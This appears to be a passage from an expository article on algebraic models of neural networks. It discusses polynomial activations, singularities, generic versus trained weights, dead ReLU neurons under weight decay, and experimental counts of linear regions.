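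Approximation can also remove singularities, so the theorems about subnetworks don't extend to ReLU networks that way. For example, the lines xy = 0 have a singular point at the origin, where they cross, but the curve xy = 0.0001 has none, even though each set lies within 0.015 of the other.

### The case for algebraic models

Polynomial activation functions are rare in practice, and Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the standard universal approximation theorems don't cover them. A network with one hidden layer that squares its activations has degree at most 2, however wide the layer is, so it can't approximate |x| between −1 and 1 with an error below 1/8. Marchetti and colleagues reply that extra layers raise the degree, and that universal approximation theorems do cover polynomial networks if the depth can vary.

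Advocates of algebraic models have a better argument that doesn't rely on approximation, which is that these models let researchers state intuitions about networks precisely, and perhaps prove them. For example, there is a theorem that generic polynomial networks of high enough degree have only reordering and rescaling symmetries. The same claim is false for ReLU networks with always-on neurons, but it gives researchers something definite to test on them.

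### Generic weights and trained weights

Many theorems about networks hold for generic weights, meaning all weights outside a set of measure zero. A random starting point almost certainly lies outside that set, but training can move the weights towards it. For example, if gradient descent on the loss w² multiplies w by 0.9 at each step, a nonzero w never reaches zero exactly but always converges to it, and the single point w = 0 has measure zero.

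Weight decay can shrink a dead neuron's weights almost to zero. A dead neuron is a ReLU neuron that is off for every training example, so its weights get no gradient from the data and only weight decay changes them. If each update multiplies the weights by 0.9999, then after 100,000 updates they are about 0.005 per cent of their original size. The weights may still be generic in the strict sense, but in practice the neuron is effectively absent. Penalties can also lead to low rank, as in the linear network whose best solution kept only one of the target's three singular values.

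Some of the earlier experiments found trained networks close to such exceptional sets. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S₅, two of the 128 hidden neurons were always off. In bilinear MNIST classifiers, ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit gave almost the classifier's full accuracy. A theorem that guarantees full rank for generic weights would be of little use for analysing such a classifier, because most of its eigenvalues could be nonzero and still barely affect accuracy.

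There is also evidence that trained weights can remain generic. A network with four inputs and one hidden layer of sixteen neurons has exactly 2,517 regions if the neurons' boundaries are in general position. Every network of this size that Gaines and Bi trained on synthetic data had 2,517 regions, so training had not made the boundaries parallel or reduced any neuron's input weights to zero. With five inputs the expected number is 6,885, but they report an average of 6,884.87, so at least one search found fewer regions than expected. They don't explain the difference. The weights of that network may not have been generic, or the search may have missed a very small region because of rounding.
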